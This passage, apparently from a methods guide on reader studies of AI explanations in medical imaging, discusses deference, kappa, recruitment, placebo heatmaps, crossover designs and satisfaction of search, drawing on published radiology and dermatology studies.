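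The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were correct only on images where the AI was also correct. An estimated 6.7 percentage points more of the students than of the physicians were deferential (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, goes further and describes resistance to bad advice as scaling directly with clinical experience.

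However, this measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. A student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis and types a different wrong one still counts as deferential. The same problem affects another finding, that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%). People who know less are more likely to fail on the two images where the AI was wrong, with or without the AI's influence.

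The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. But with 153 physicians split across eight conditions, each condition had about 19, so the increase amounts to about four people.

### Which readers benefit?

If explanations help some people and harm others, a hospital would like to know in advance which people are in each group. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to predict this, using data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 cases, with and without AI predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, and Yu and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the reference standard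 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4. For the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from an increase of 8.9 to a reduction of 5.6. Some of this spread is measurement error, so Yu and colleagues also used a method that pulls each radiologist's estimate towards the average. After this correction, the AI reduced error by an average of 0.47 points for the half of the radiologists who responded better and increased it by an average of 0.36 for the other half.

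Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools nor unaided skill predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit from AI on another, so that regression to the mean would not make weaker radiologists appear to benefit more. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, but one has an unlucky day and scores 65% unaided while the other scores 75%. If both then score 75% with the AI, the first appears to have gained 10 points because of being weaker. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong relationship between low skill and large benefit, but it was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

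Yu and colleagues found that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists' estimates worse. They tested predictions, not explanations, but readers may differ just as much in how they respond to explanations.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They showed 76 dermatologists 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with an AI's diagnosis and later with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The explanation named a feature that dermatologists look for and marked where it was. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). It rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

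These counts are weak evidence of who benefited. With 16 images, changing one answer moves a reader's accuracy by about 6 points, so chance may explain the results of many of the 34 and the 20. The dermatologists also saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the average gain.

Chanda and colleagues tracked the dermatologists' eyes with a webcam or a dedicated device. The dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the AI, both without explanations (19.6 fixations against 14.2) and with them (22.7 against 16.7). They seem to have studied the disputed cases more closely, although eye tracking cannot show what they were thinking. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, but they did not gain more or less from the explanations. The group's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable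 AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found larger gains among more experienced readers. This difference may arise because the earlier study measured experience by how often dermatologists used the magnifying technique, whereas the later one counted years in the profession.

A reader's attitude to AI may be more informative than their job title. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that clinicians' prior attitude to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than expertise or explanations. Only five of the studies it covered measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured trust, reliance and performance in ten sonographers who estimated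 fetal age from ultrasound images. With all three measures, investigators can tell a reader who ignored the explanations from one who made mistakes by following them.

### What kappa leaves out

Investigators often measure how much readers differ with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. In the mammography study, the median kappa for diagnoses was 0.47, using a version that gives partial credit for near agreement. The median kappa for the decision to biopsy was 0.49, even though the typical pair of radiologists agreed on that decision for 85% of the women.

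One reason for this gap is that kappa depends on the prevalence of what readers are looking for. Suppose two readers each catch 80% of a model's wrong outputs and accept 90% of its right ones, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often they agree at different model error rates.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.49 |
| 20% | 79% | 0.43 |
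| 5% | 81% | 0.20 |

The readers are equally good in every row. As wrong outputs become rarer, both readers accept most outputs and would often agree by chance. Kappa therefore falls even though raw agreement rises. For the same readers, kappa will tend to be higher in an enriched study than in ordinary work, and comparing kappas from studies with different error rates is misleading.

Kappa also does not distinguish a difference in threshold from a difference in judgement. Suppose two readers rank 100 outputs in the same order of suspicion, but one flags the top 10 and the other the top 40. They agree on 70 outputs, and kappa is only 0.29. An investigator who saw only the kappa might conclude that the readers saw different things in the outputs, when they differ only in how cautious they are.

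Readers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. If kappa rises after investigators add explanations, readers may have become more accurate, or they may just be following the AI more often. To compare conditions, investigators need to score readers against the right answers.

### Deciding whom to recruit

A study's results extend to new readers only if the readers in the study resemble them. Beam and colleagues randomly selected 50 accredited mammography centres across the United States and recruited their radiologists, so they could draw conclusions about American radiologists in general. The study that Howard describes recruited readers in a more typical way. The team contacted 15 radiologists it knew professionally, of whom nine agreed, and found the tenth reader by calling a number in the Yellow Pages. Doctors who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually keen on it, so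 investigators should at least ask readers about their attitudes to AI before the first case and report the answers.

The right population depends on who will use the explanations. For an app that checks moles at home, it is the public. For a hospital's pneumothorax model, it is the doctors who will read the X-rays at night as well as the senior radiologists. For an audit of a model before release, it may be machine-learning engineers.

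Job titles and self-descriptions are poor substitutes for measuring skill. According to UChicago Medicine's *Ability to read mammograms varies widely*, some general radiologists who rated their skills as advanced scored lower on a test than others who called themselves novices. Howard's ten radiologists had read between 200 and 6,000 mammograms in the previous year. Neither this experience nor any other characteristic significantly predicted their accuracy, although ten readers are too few to rule out a relationship. Investigators can measure skill better with a short unaided test on separate cases.

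Crowdworkers cost much less than doctors, and they are suitable when the task requires no medical knowledge, such as noticing that a heatmap highlights a hospital tag or predicting a model's output from patterns learned during the study. They are a poor choice when readers need outside knowledge to recognise that an explanation is wrong. Xu and colleagues taught their lay participants the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as irregular borders, but wrong advice with a written explanation that cited such signs still lowered their accuracy by 21 points.

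Crowdworkers can be useful even if they are less accurate than experts, as long as explanations change both groups' performance in the same way. Investigators can check this by giving a small group of experts and a larger group of crowdworkers the same cases and conditions, then comparing the difference between conditions in each group. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the effects may differ, since written explanations had the highest average gain among lay people and the lowest among physicians. But the two groups did different tasks, and the physicians' ranking is uncertain. Investigators also need to run this check for students, and for language models that stand in for human judges.

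### Training and attention checks

Readers may perform badly because they do not understand a heatmap, rather than because it lacks information. Training before the test can prevent this. Xu and colleagues gave lay people a tutorial, instructions on the AI's explanations and two practice questions with feedback. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' data first saw example predictions from the same AI, which could help them judge how much to rely on it.

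Practice cases for the pneumothorax model should include wrong outputs as well as right ones, because readers who see only successes will learn to trust the model too much. The cases should not reveal a planted flaw that readers will later have to find. Training should take the same time in every condition, because the effect of extra practice could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations. The amount of training also affects which users the result applies to. If a study gives readers an hour of training and the hospital gives its doctors none, the study may overestimate how much the explanations will help.

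Online studies also need a way to detect people who click through without looking. Xu and colleagues put attention checks in the middle of the task and excluded people who averaged less than 10 seconds or more than 5 minutes per image. An attention check, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, should be easy for anyone who is paying attention. Using a difficult X-ray as the check would also exclude less skilled readers.

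Excluding fast readers is also risky, because explanations may work partly by making people faster, as the boxes drawn on X-rays seem to have done in the ChestAId experiment. A strict minimum reading time could remove readers who were overrelying on the AI, and more of them from one condition than from another. Investigators should set the minimum before collecting data, report how many people it excludes in each condition, and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

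## Comparison conditions and reading order

When a doctor diagnoses more accurately with a heatmap, the cause may be the heatmap, the model's answer beside it, or just a second look at the scan. Investigators can separate these causes only if some readers see the same cases with one of the three removed. They also have to decide whether each reader works under one condition or several, and in what order.

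### Four conditions

A full study of the pneumothorax model would compare four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the model's label, with the label and a heatmap, and with the label and a placebo heatmap, which looks real but carries no information about the model.

| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Label vs no AI | Effect of the advice |
| Label and heatmap vs no AI | Effect of the advice and the explanation together |
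| Label and heatmap vs label | Effect of adding the explanation, including any effect of its mere presence |
| Label and placebo vs label | Effect of adding something that looks like an explanation |
| Label and heatmap vs label and placebo | Effect of the information in the explanation |

A hospital deciding whether to buy the whole system may need only the comparison with no AI. If it already uses the model and is deciding whether to turn on the heatmaps, it needs the comparison with the label alone. Researchers who want to claim that readers learned something about the model from the heatmap need the comparison with the placebo.

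Many studies allow none of these comparisons. Ud Din and colleagues classified 20 of their 51 clinical studies as having no formal comparison condition.

### The neurosurgeon study without its middle condition

The study of 35 neurosurgeons mentioned earlier shows how much the advice-alone condition can matter. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked the neurosurgeons to judge from MRI scans whether brain tumours were glioblastomas, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or lower-grade gliomas. Each neurosurgeon was due to read 25 scans, and the AI was right on 88% of them. For each scan, the neurosurgeon answered first unaided, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a final time after seeing a heatmap.

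| Comparison | Average accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided vs prediction | 82.5% vs 87.7% | 0.002 |
| Unaided vs prediction and heatmap | 82.5% vs 88.5% | 0.0004 |
| Prediction vs prediction and heatmap | 87.7% vs 88.5% | 0.35 |

Jin and colleagues would have reported a highly significant gain of 6 points for "explainable AI" if they had skipped the second answer. Of those 6 points, 5.2 came before the readers had seen a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues judge the study positively without mentioning the result from the second answer, although elsewhere in their review they question what the heatmaps added.

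Jin and colleagues also published counts of the decisions, which make it possible to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

| Neurosurgeon's answer | Correct when AI was wrong (89 decisions) | Correct when AI was right (670 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50 (56%) | 576 (86%) |
| With prediction | 42 (47%) | 612 (91%) |
| With prediction and heatmap | 43 (48%) | 616 (92%) |

The neurosurgeons lost eight correct answers because of wrong predictions and regained a net total of one with the heatmaps. By these counts, overall accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.2% with the prediction and to 86.8% with the heatmap. These gains are smaller than those in the averages above because six neurosurgeons stopped early, and an average across readers gives someone who read two scans the same weight as someone who read 25.

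The neurosurgeons changed 44 answers after seeing the prediction but only 13 after seeing the heatmap. They had already answered twice by then, and people may be reluctant to change their minds a second time. The study therefore measures what a heatmap adds for someone who has already considered the prediction, and the effect could be larger if the neurosurgeons saw both together.

Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons whether they wanted a heatmap for each scan, then showed it regardless of the answer. Two-thirds of the neurosurgeons said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. Neurosurgeons were more likely to want a heatmap when they disagreed with the AI. If a hospital offered heatmaps only on request, most would go unseen, so a study that makes readers look at every heatmap does not estimate the effect of offering them.

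### Placebo explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from a psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said it was because she had to make copies, which they already knew.

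Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw explanations of how the app used her details, and ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

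| Explanations | Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebo | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Without the placebo group, Eiband and colleagues might have concluded that understanding the algorithm made people trust it. They recommend a placebo baseline for future studies because comparing an explanation only with no explanation cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of receiving any explanation.

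However, the groups were very small, and a difference between 0 of 10 and 4 of 10 could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The placebo also had some content, since users read that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. This promise may have persuaded the four people in the placebo group who chose the salad, as they said they wanted the best result for the mother.

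Later experiments have tested explanations that sound plausible but do not reflect how the system works, with conflicting results. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task in which they could hardly judge its answers. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported more trust than those who saw only the predictions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. The results may differ because most people have opinions about pop songs and can tell when an explanation is unconvincing. If so, placebo results from laypeople may not hold for doctors reading familiar scans.

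A placebo heatmap is harder to design than an empty sentence. A random patch of colour over the shoulder may make readers think the model is confused, and they may then reject good advice. The real heatmap would beat such a placebo even if it had no value of its own. Investigators can detect this problem if they include a condition that shows the label alone, because readers would do worse with the placebo than with no explanation. A more convincing placebo might be a heatmap from another patient's X-ray with the same label. For a written rationale, it might be a restatement of the patient's history at the same length. Investigators should tell participants about the deception afterwards, and nobody should use placebo explanations in the care of real patients.

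### When the explanation changes the advice

To isolate an explanation's effect, investigators also have to keep the advice the same in every condition that includes AI. This is difficult with language models, because asking a model to explain itself can change its answer.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 radiologists in the United States. Each read the same 20 cases from a collection published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to work without support or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

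- a standard output, which gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each
- a chain-of-thought explanation, which gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
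| No support | 24 | | |
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% for its first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The gain of 12.2 points includes the effect of the advice, because the comparison group had no AI. Comparison with the standard output comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. The step-by-step group was 7.2 points ahead of the standard-output group (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points ahead of the differential-diagnosis group (3.2 to 16.3).

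However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The difference between 75% and 80% is only one case in 20, but radiologists usually adopted about nine in ten of GPT-4's correct diagnoses. One extra correct diagnosis could therefore raise a group's accuracy by up to about 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2 points. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in three fewer cases in the differential format than in the step-by-step format, which could account for all 9.7 points.

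Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways. They first fitted a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The step-by-step group kept its advantage over both the standard output (p = 0.016) and the differential diagnosis (p < 0.001). They then restricted the analysis to cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three.

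| Group | Accuracy on the restricted cases |
|---|---|
| No support | 77.6% |
| Standard output | 89.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 94.0% |

On these cases, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the restriction, which removed the cases where AI support most affected radiologists' decisions. That could reasonably explain a missed effect, since the percentages are consistent with only eight cases remaining, and accuracy was already so high that there was little room for improvement. But the three formats also differed in correctness on the excluded cases, so much of the original advantage may have come from better advice. The regression does little to rule this out, because it estimates the effect of correct advice from a small number of cases.

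The radiologists' responses to wrong advice are also inconclusive. Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, and it may have done so compared with the differential diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 63% to 80% of the time with a differential diagnosis, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. But they did so 25% to 31% of the time with the standard output, so there is no sign that the reasoning made them more critical than brief advice did. Even this comparison is uncertain because the wrong diagnoses occurred in different cases.

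The formats also differed in average length, with 63 words for the standard output, 189 for the step-by-step explanation and 209 for the differential diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues controlled for output length, the time radiologists took and the length of their answers, the 12.2-point gain shrank to 4.6 points but remained significant (p = 0.012). The smaller figure is hard to interpret because an explanation might work by making people take more time. A placebo text of about 190 words would have better tested whether length mattered.

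Spitzer and colleagues regard the varying accuracy as a strength, because a hospital that changes the prompt will also change the advice. It is a strength if the hospital wants to choose a prompt. To test whether the reasoning itself helps, they could have shown one group GPT-4's full step-by-step output and another group only the final diagnosis from that output, so that both groups saw the same diagnosis for each case. This method has an advantage over asking a second model to justify a fixed diagnosis, as Xu and colleagues did, because it keeps the reasoning the model produced while reaching its answer.

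### Sequential, between-reader and crossover layouts

Jin and colleagues used a sequential layout, in which the same person judges each case several times as more information appears. Spitzer and colleagues used a between-reader layout, in which each person sees only one condition. In a crossover layout, each person sees every condition in separate sessions, and the order differs between groups.

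| Layout | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each reader provides their own baseline in one session | The explanation always comes last, when readers have already answered |
| Between-reader | Nothing carries over from one condition to another | Groups may differ in skill |
| Crossover | Each reader provides their own baseline, and the order is balanced | Readers may remember cases or what they learned about the model |

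In a sequential study, readers may improve just because they look again, regardless of what the investigators added. To measure this effect, a separate group could answer the same number of times without receiving anything new. Investigators could then subtract any gain in that group's accuracy from the main group's gain.

A between-reader layout adds noise. Among Jin and colleagues' neurosurgeons, unaided accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. If two groups of 24 readers came from a population that varied this much, their average accuracies would differ by more than 2.5 points about a third of the time, even if the explanations had no effect. Gallas warns that investigators who do not use the same readers in both conditions need more readers, cases and observations. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that differences in skill may have affected their results and recommend crossover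 studies as a next step.

Dropouts can also bias a between-reader study. Of the 156 people who agreed to join Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, 42 did not finish. If the longer explanations drove away the less patient radiologists, those who remained may have been more careful than the readers in the other groups. Investigators should report how many people leave each group.

Gallas describes the crossover in the mammography study that compared digital images with film. In the first session, a reader saw one set of cases in digital form and another on film. In the second, the reader saw the same sets with the formats exchanged. Because each session included both, practice and fatigue affected both formats about equally. A washout period between the sessions gave readers time to forget the individual cases. It averaged 68 days and lasted at least 27, which is close to the four-week minimum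 that FDA recommends.

How well readers remember a case probably depends on the material. Normal chest X-rays look much alike, but readers may remember a striking written rationale or a patient with an unusual history for months. Investigators can test recall by mixing new cases into the second session and asking readers which cases they have seen before.

Washout does not prevent fatigue within a session. Twenty of the step-by-step explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' study total almost 3,800 words, compared with about 1,250 for twenty standard outputs. Readers of the longer texts may be skimming by the end, so each reader should see the cases in a different random order, as in that study. If all readers followed the same order, the last few cases would look harder than they are.

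Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, combined a sequential layout with a between-reader one. They asked 31 medical geneticists to look at photographs of 18 children and decide which of five genetic syndromes each child had, if any. Everyone answered first unaided and then again with the AI's output. For the second answer, 18 geneticists saw only the AI's predicted probabilities, while the other 13 also saw heatmaps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. The investigators chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

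| Change from unaided accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +19.0 | −21.3 | +5.6 |
| Prediction and explanation | +14.6 | −20.5 | +3.1 |

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The design is still attractive because the unaided answers can be used to adjust for differences in skill, and the prediction-only group never saw an explanation.

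### Advice before or after the reader's own judgement

Readers can see the AI's advice when they open a case or only after they have recorded their own opinion. For software that marks suspicious regions, FDA distinguishes concurrent reading, in which the marks are present from the start, from second reading, in which they appear after an initial interpretation. It lists this timing among the factors that may affect clinicians' performance, along with the number, size and shape of the marks and the user's knowledge of what the software is designed to find. Investigators should therefore use the reading order that people will follow in practice and display the heatmap the same way throughout.

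*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders in a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs). Forty-four cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. In the human-first group, readers gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and could revise their own, then saw a written explanation and gave a final answer. In the AI-first group, readers saw the AI's diagnosis with the ECG before giving their first answer, and then saw the explanation.

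Cabitza and colleagues also had 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans, again with a simulated AI. Every radiologist worked in both orders and saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for half of the scans in each order. Across the two studies, accuracy was higher when the AI's advice came first. Explanations sometimes had no effect or made accuracy worse, which Cabitza and colleagues call the "white-box paradox".

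AI-first readers could have been more accurate partly because they deferred to an AI that was better than they were. Deference cannot be the whole explanation, because these readers were also more accurate than the AI alone. The finding may not be general, as Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of order on final accuracy. *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026) compares nine ways of combining human and AI judgements and concludes that a well-structured process can matter more than the performance of the individual people or models.

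AI-first reading also prevents investigators from learning what the reader would have said unaided. If the reader gives the AI's wrong diagnosis, investigators cannot tell whether the AI caused the mistake. They could use a group reading without AI to estimate how often the AI causes such mistakes, but not to determine whether it caused a particular one. Human-first reading records the reader's unaided answer, though asking for it may make readers more independent than they would normally be.

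A further report on the ECG experiment, *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), covers readers' opinions. A cardiologist wrote all the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. Readers did not rate these significantly lower than the good ones, though with only 20 explanations the comparison is imprecise. Reading order made almost no difference to the ratings, so an investigator who collected only opinions would have missed the effect of order on accuracy.

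### When readers learn the model

Cabitza and colleagues arranged for the AI's advice and explanation to be right for each of the first five ECGs, so that early mistakes would not make readers distrust it. All six mistakes therefore fell among the remaining 15 cases, where the AI was wrong 40% of the time. Readers who relied on it too much in those later cases may have been responding to its early success.

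Carryover is the effect of earlier cases or conditions on later judgements. In a comparison of two imaging methods, it is mostly a nuisance, and a washout period between readings reduces it because people forget individual scans. But someone who learns from a heatmap that a pneumothorax model reacts to chest drains will probably remember this four weeks later, and can use it to judge the model's next label even without a heatmap.

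Suppose readers detect a model's mistakes with 70% accuracy when they see labels alone and 76% when they also see heatmaps. Suppose also that readers who have used the heatmaps still reach 74% after the heatmaps are removed. In a crossover study, half of the readers start with labels alone and the other half start with heatmaps.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Labels first | Label alone: 70% | Label and heatmap: 76% |
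| Heatmaps first | Label and heatmap: 76% | Label alone: 74% |

Averaged over both sessions, accuracy is 76% with heatmaps and 72% without, so the study reports a benefit of 4 points instead of 6. The measured benefit shrinks as readers learn more from the heatmaps. A longer washout would help only if readers forgot how the model behaved, which a hospital would not want.

The sequential layout has the same weakness. Jin and colleagues' neurosurgeons saw a heatmap for the first scan before they judged the second, so by the 25th scan they had already studied 24 heatmaps when they answered with the prediction alone. If they had learned from the heatmaps when to trust the AI, those answers would have improved as well, and the 0.8-point difference would understate the benefit. This layout could not have detected whether they learned this.

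Comparing only the first sessions gives the correct 6 points in the example above, but it turns the crossover into a between-reader study and discards half the data. If investigators expect readers to learn the model, it is better to assign each reader to one kind of explanation from the start and measure everyone's unaided skill beforehand, as Sümer and colleagues did. They can then plot accuracy over successive blocks of cases. A benefit that grows from block to block suggests readers are learning from the explanations, while a constant benefit suggests each explanation helps only with its own case.

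Another solution is to use a different model in each session. One pneumothorax model might rely on chest drains and another on a hospital tag, so knowing the first model's flaw would not help a reader catch the second's mistakes. Each model should appear equally often with and without heatmaps, because one flaw may be easier to notice than another. The models also have to actually behave differently. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the supposedly different AIs were the same classifier, so anything participants learned about its mistakes could still have helped them later. Even with different models, readers may learn a general habit, such as looking for drains and tags, and carry it into the next session.

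Investigators can also make carryover the main result. Two groups would practise on the same cases, one with labels alone and the other with labels and heatmaps, and then both would take a test on new cases with labels alone. In the invented example, readers who had used heatmaps would score 4 points higher on this test. Practice alone could not explain the difference, because both groups would have had the same amount. A third group that practised with placebo heatmaps would show whether readers had learned from the information in the heatmaps or had just paid closer attention because something was highlighted. Testing everyone again a month later would show how much they remembered.

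## Satisfaction of search: what readers miss after a first finding

A reader can judge a case correctly and still miss something important in it. A radiologist who notices a nodule on a chest X-ray will rightly call the X-ray abnormal but may overlook a broken rib on the same image. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for cases where readers miss or fail to report an abnormality because they have already found another. It can account for up to a third of errors in some kinds of radiological reading, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of work by radiologists and psychologists.

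Explanations might have the same effect. If a heatmap shows an auditor that the pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, the auditor may report the drains and never notice that the model also relies on a hospital tag. Engineers could then fix one flaw and release a model that still has the other.

### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

Doctors described satisfaction of search in the 1960s, but they could not prove it by counting what readers missed in patients with several abnormalities. One abnormality is usually harder to see than the others, and a reader who finds only the easy one might have missed the hard one anyway. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, got round this problem by altering the images:

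1. They collected chest X-rays, some of which showed a native abnormality, meaning one that the patient really had.
2. They made a second version of each X-ray by adding a simulated nodule that did not overlap the native abnormality.
3. Readers judged both versions and rated how confident they were in each finding.
4. The investigators ignored everything readers reported about the nodules and scored only the responses to the native abnormalities.
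5. They estimated the area under each reader's ROC curve with and without the nodules, and compared the averages.

The native abnormality was physically identical in the X-rays with and without a nodule, so differences in how hard it was to see did not affect the comparison. Readers' average area under the ROC curve was significantly lower when the X-rays contained a nodule (p = 0.025). The drop was less clear when the investigators pooled all the ratings into one curve (p = 0.080), but pooling ignores differences in how readers use the rating scale.

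### Missing an abnormality and not reporting it

A reader who leaves a broken rib out of the report may have failed to tell it from a normal rib, or may have suspected a fracture but wanted stronger evidence before reporting it. Investigators can tell which happened only if they also count false alarms. For example, they could have a reader judge 100 X-rays with a rib fracture and 100 without, first as they are and then with a nodule added to each.

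| Version | Fractures reported | False reports of a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| No nodule | 60 | 20 |
| Nodule added, reader less accurate | 50 | 20 |
| Nodule added, reader more reluctant to report | 50 | 14 |

The reader loses ten fractures in each of the two lower rows. The AUC falls in the middle row, but it can stay the same in the bottom row, where only the reader's threshold has changed.

Early experiments seemed to show that readers became less accurate after a first finding, but later ones mostly show that they became more reluctant to report another. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, 2013), 18 radiology residents and fellows read 70 chest CT examinations with and without added nodules. Another 14 readers read a revised set with more conspicuous native abnormalities. Both groups missed more native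 abnormalities when nodules had been added, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and the area under the ROC curve did not change.

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the original experiment with digital X-rays. Twenty radiologists read 64 images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the images had native abnormalities. The nodules had no detectable effect on accuracy (P = .93) but made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything else (P < .001). The investigators also reanalysed the early experiments with modern methods and found the same reluctance in addition to the loss of accuracy. They do not know why the effect changed, but suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible.

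*The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (Krupinski, Berbaum and Schartz) shows the size of the shift more clearly. When nodules were added, the share of native abnormalities that readers reported fell from 39% to 33% and the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 5%, averaged over the range of thresholds that readers used. An investigator who looked only at the missed abnormalities would have concluded that the readers had become less able to see them.

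A patient whose fracture goes unreported is no better off if the radiologist saw it, but failing to see a fracture and failing to report it have different remedies. A hospital could tell reluctant readers to report weaker suspicions, but this would not help readers who cannot distinguish the abnormality from its surroundings.

### Errors of search, recognition and decision

The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the idea that readers stop looking once they have found something. To test this, researchers track readers' eye movements and sort misses into three kinds. In a search error, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error, the reader looks long enough to recognise it but dismisses it. Adamo and colleagues warn that a single cutoff for viewing time can misclassify errors, because some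 abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

Early results were evidence against the idea that readers stop searching too soon. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991), ten observers spent about 46 seconds on a typical chest X-ray, and they searched just as long whether it contained two abnormalities, one or none. On average, they found the added nodule after 18 seconds and the abnormality already in the X-ray after 25.

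Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, recorded where 20 radiologists looked. When the radiologists missed a native abnormality, they had still looked at the area around it for an average of 7.8 seconds if a nodule was present and 7.5 seconds if not.

In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), 20 observers read 58 chest X-rays aloud. They named every suspicious feature they considered and said separately which abnormalities they would report. Mentioning a shadow but leaving it out of the report counted as a decision error. Most of the remaining misses due to satisfaction of search were recognition errors, since the observers had never mentioned the abnormality.

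But speaking aloud also weakened the effect. The area under the ROC curve no longer fell when a nodule was present, and a small effect appeared only in a closer comparison of individual misses. The investigators suspect that the observers searched more systematically because they were describing what they looked at. An explanation study that asks readers to think aloud could hide satisfaction of search in the same way.

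More recent evidence suggests that readers do sometimes cut their search short, and that total reading time can conceal this. In the CT experiment in *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total hardly changed even though they searched the rest of the scan less. This weakens a 2015 finding that adding nodules did not affect inspection time (P = .58), because time spent examining the nodule may have replaced time spent searching elsewhere.

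Searching less of a scan can also look like reluctance to report abnormalities. A reader who does so will find fewer real abnormalities and fewer false ones, which may appear in the ROC analysis as a stricter threshold. To tell whether readers suspected an abnormality without reporting it or never suspected one, investigators need to record where readers looked as well as their ratings.

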